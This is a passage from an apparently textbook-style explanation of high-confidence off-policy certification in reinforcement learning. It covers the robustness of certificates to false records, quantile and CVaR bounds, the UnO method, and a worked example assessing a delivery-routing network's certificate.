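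A few mistakes in the data have little effect on a certified average return from direct runs. With returns between 0 and 1, one false record among 400 shifts moves the average by at most 0.0025. To raise a certified return from 0.70 to 0.74, someone would have to record about 16 total failures as perfect shifts. Certificates for rare failures are more sensitive to mistakes. A developer who sees no failures in 2,995 episodes can certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but if one failure went unrecorded, the correct bound is about 1.6 in 1,000.

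Importance weighting can give one record as much influence as thousands of others. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied how many false records a safety test can tolerate in the worst case. They point out that protection against deliberate tampering also covers accidental errors, such as a misread doctor's note or a faulty sensor.

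Ozisik and Thomas used a small gridworld and a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 genuine records in each. In both, the new policy was worse than the old one, and the safety test almost always rejected it on clean data. With ordinary importance weights, 49 false records, or about 3 per cent of the data, were enough to make the test accept the new policy, while with self-normalised weights one was enough. They caution that this does not make ordinary weights more robust in general, because the self-normalised estimates were more accurate and so were already close to the threshold.

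Their more robust variant, Panacea, caps the weights. The user specifies how many records might be false and how much they may raise the bound, and the algorithm calculates the largest cap that stays within that limit. With 1,500 records, δ = 0.05 and a permitted rise of 0.1, their formula for ordinary weights gives a cap of about 150 for one false record and 3 for 49. Over long episodes, a cap of 3 can remove most of a good policy's return from the estimate, so protecting against many false records leads to more refusals.

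The protection also depends on the user's figures. The guarantee no longer holds if the data contain more false records than the user allowed for. If the permitted rise is too large, the algorithm cuts off no weights and provides no protection. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating the number of false records from the data-processing system's known error rates.

One simple warning sign is that a certificate depends on a few records. The assessor can recompute the bound without the record that has the largest weighted return, and inspect that record if the result changes from pass to fail. The assessor should not delete the record just because it is unusual, since rare genuine events can look like errors.

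### Whether the average is the right quantity

A good average return can hide a few disastrous shifts, just as a low average harm score can hide a few very harmful answers from a language model. An assessor should compare the certified quantity with the harm the user wants to avoid, and check the lowest returns in the data as well as the mean.

A quantile certificate bounds how often low returns occur. If the lowest return in 59 independent shifts is 0.60, the owner can certify at 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of shifts return less than 0.60. This requires only a small sample, but the certificate doesn't measure how bad those shifts are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account by averaging the returns over the worst shifts.

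Certifying CVaR can take far more data than certifying the mean. A standard confidence band for the whole distribution of returns has a one-sided margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) at every point, the same as Hoeffding's margin for the mean. CVaR for the worst 5 per cent averages over only a twentieth of the shifts, so its margin can be 20 times as wide. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 then takes about 60,000 shifts, compared with 150 for the mean. With 600 shifts or fewer, the band cannot certify any value above 0 for this CVaR.

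The 2021 method by Chandak and colleagues, called UnO, builds a similar band from logged data:

1. Choose several return levels. For each one, estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at or below it, by adding the importance weights of the logged episodes at or below that level and dividing by the number of episodes.
2. Compute an upper and a lower bound on each probability, and divide δ among the levels.
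3. Fill in the gaps. The probability of a return at or below a level can only rise as the level rises, so each bound also limits the probabilities at neighbouring levels.
4. Find the distribution inside the band with the lowest mean, quantile or CVaR. That value is the certificate.

Suppose the band shows that at most 10 per cent of shifts return 0.5 or less. In the worst case, a tenth of shifts return 0 and the rest return just over 0.5. The certified mean is then 0.45, and the certified CVaR for the worst 20 per cent of shifts is 0.25. All such certificates hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can choose one after seeing the data.

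In three simulated tasks, UnO's mean bounds were competitive with the specialised bound from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Its variance bounds sometimes needed only a tenth as much data as an earlier specialised method. Bounding the variance and CVaR took more data than bounding the median, because they depend heavily on rare returns. The old policies in these tests took the new policy's actions at least half the time, so no single step had a weight above 2. UnO still uses whole-episode weights, so long episodes remain a problem.

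### Reading an invented certificate

A company presents this certificate for a network that chooses delivery routes: "At 95 per cent confidence, the expected return is at least 0.75." The required return is 0.70. The evidence is a log of 10,000 shifts from January to June, with 500 from each of 20 warehouses. At the start of each shift, the old software chose one of two routes at random and recorded the probability, 0.5. Given the same orders for the day, the network always picks the same route. A logged shift therefore has a weight of 2 if the network would pick the logged route and 0 otherwise. The weighted returns average 0.78, and Hoeffding's inequality for a range of 2 gives a margin of 0.024.

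Counting each shift as one sample is acceptable for these 20 warehouses if the shifts are independent. For a new warehouse, each sample is a warehouse, so n is 20, the margin is 0.55, and the certified return falls to 0.23. The company cannot use the shift-based certificate to sell the network elsewhere.

More urgently, the comparison over time shows that the weighted returns fell from an average of 0.81 in January to March to 0.75 in April to June. Their standard deviation is about 0.8, so the difference is almost four standard errors. If the decline is steady, the expected return was about 0.72 at the end of June and will reach 0.70 at the end of July. The certificate does not support a launch in August.

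The action probabilities pass the check. The software recorded them, there is only one decision per shift, and the average weight is 1.01, within one standard error of 1. The company can also allow for some false records. Each false record can raise the average by at most 0.0002, so if the company knows that no more than 1 per cent of its records are wrong, the bound falls by at most 0.02 and stays above 0.70.

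One of the company's customers has a contract that allows at most 5 per cent of shifts to deliver fewer than half their parcels, so the mean is the wrong quantity to certify for that customer. The share of such shifts is 7 per cent in the weighted log, so the company has no basis for certifying that limit.

A new test of the network would avoid relying on old data, but it may be too slow. If the average return is 0.72, certifying 0.70 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 3,700 shifts. Collecting them at the pace of the original log would take more than two months, and the expected return would fall by another 0.04 in that time if the decline continued. The company should find out why returns are falling before it starts the test.
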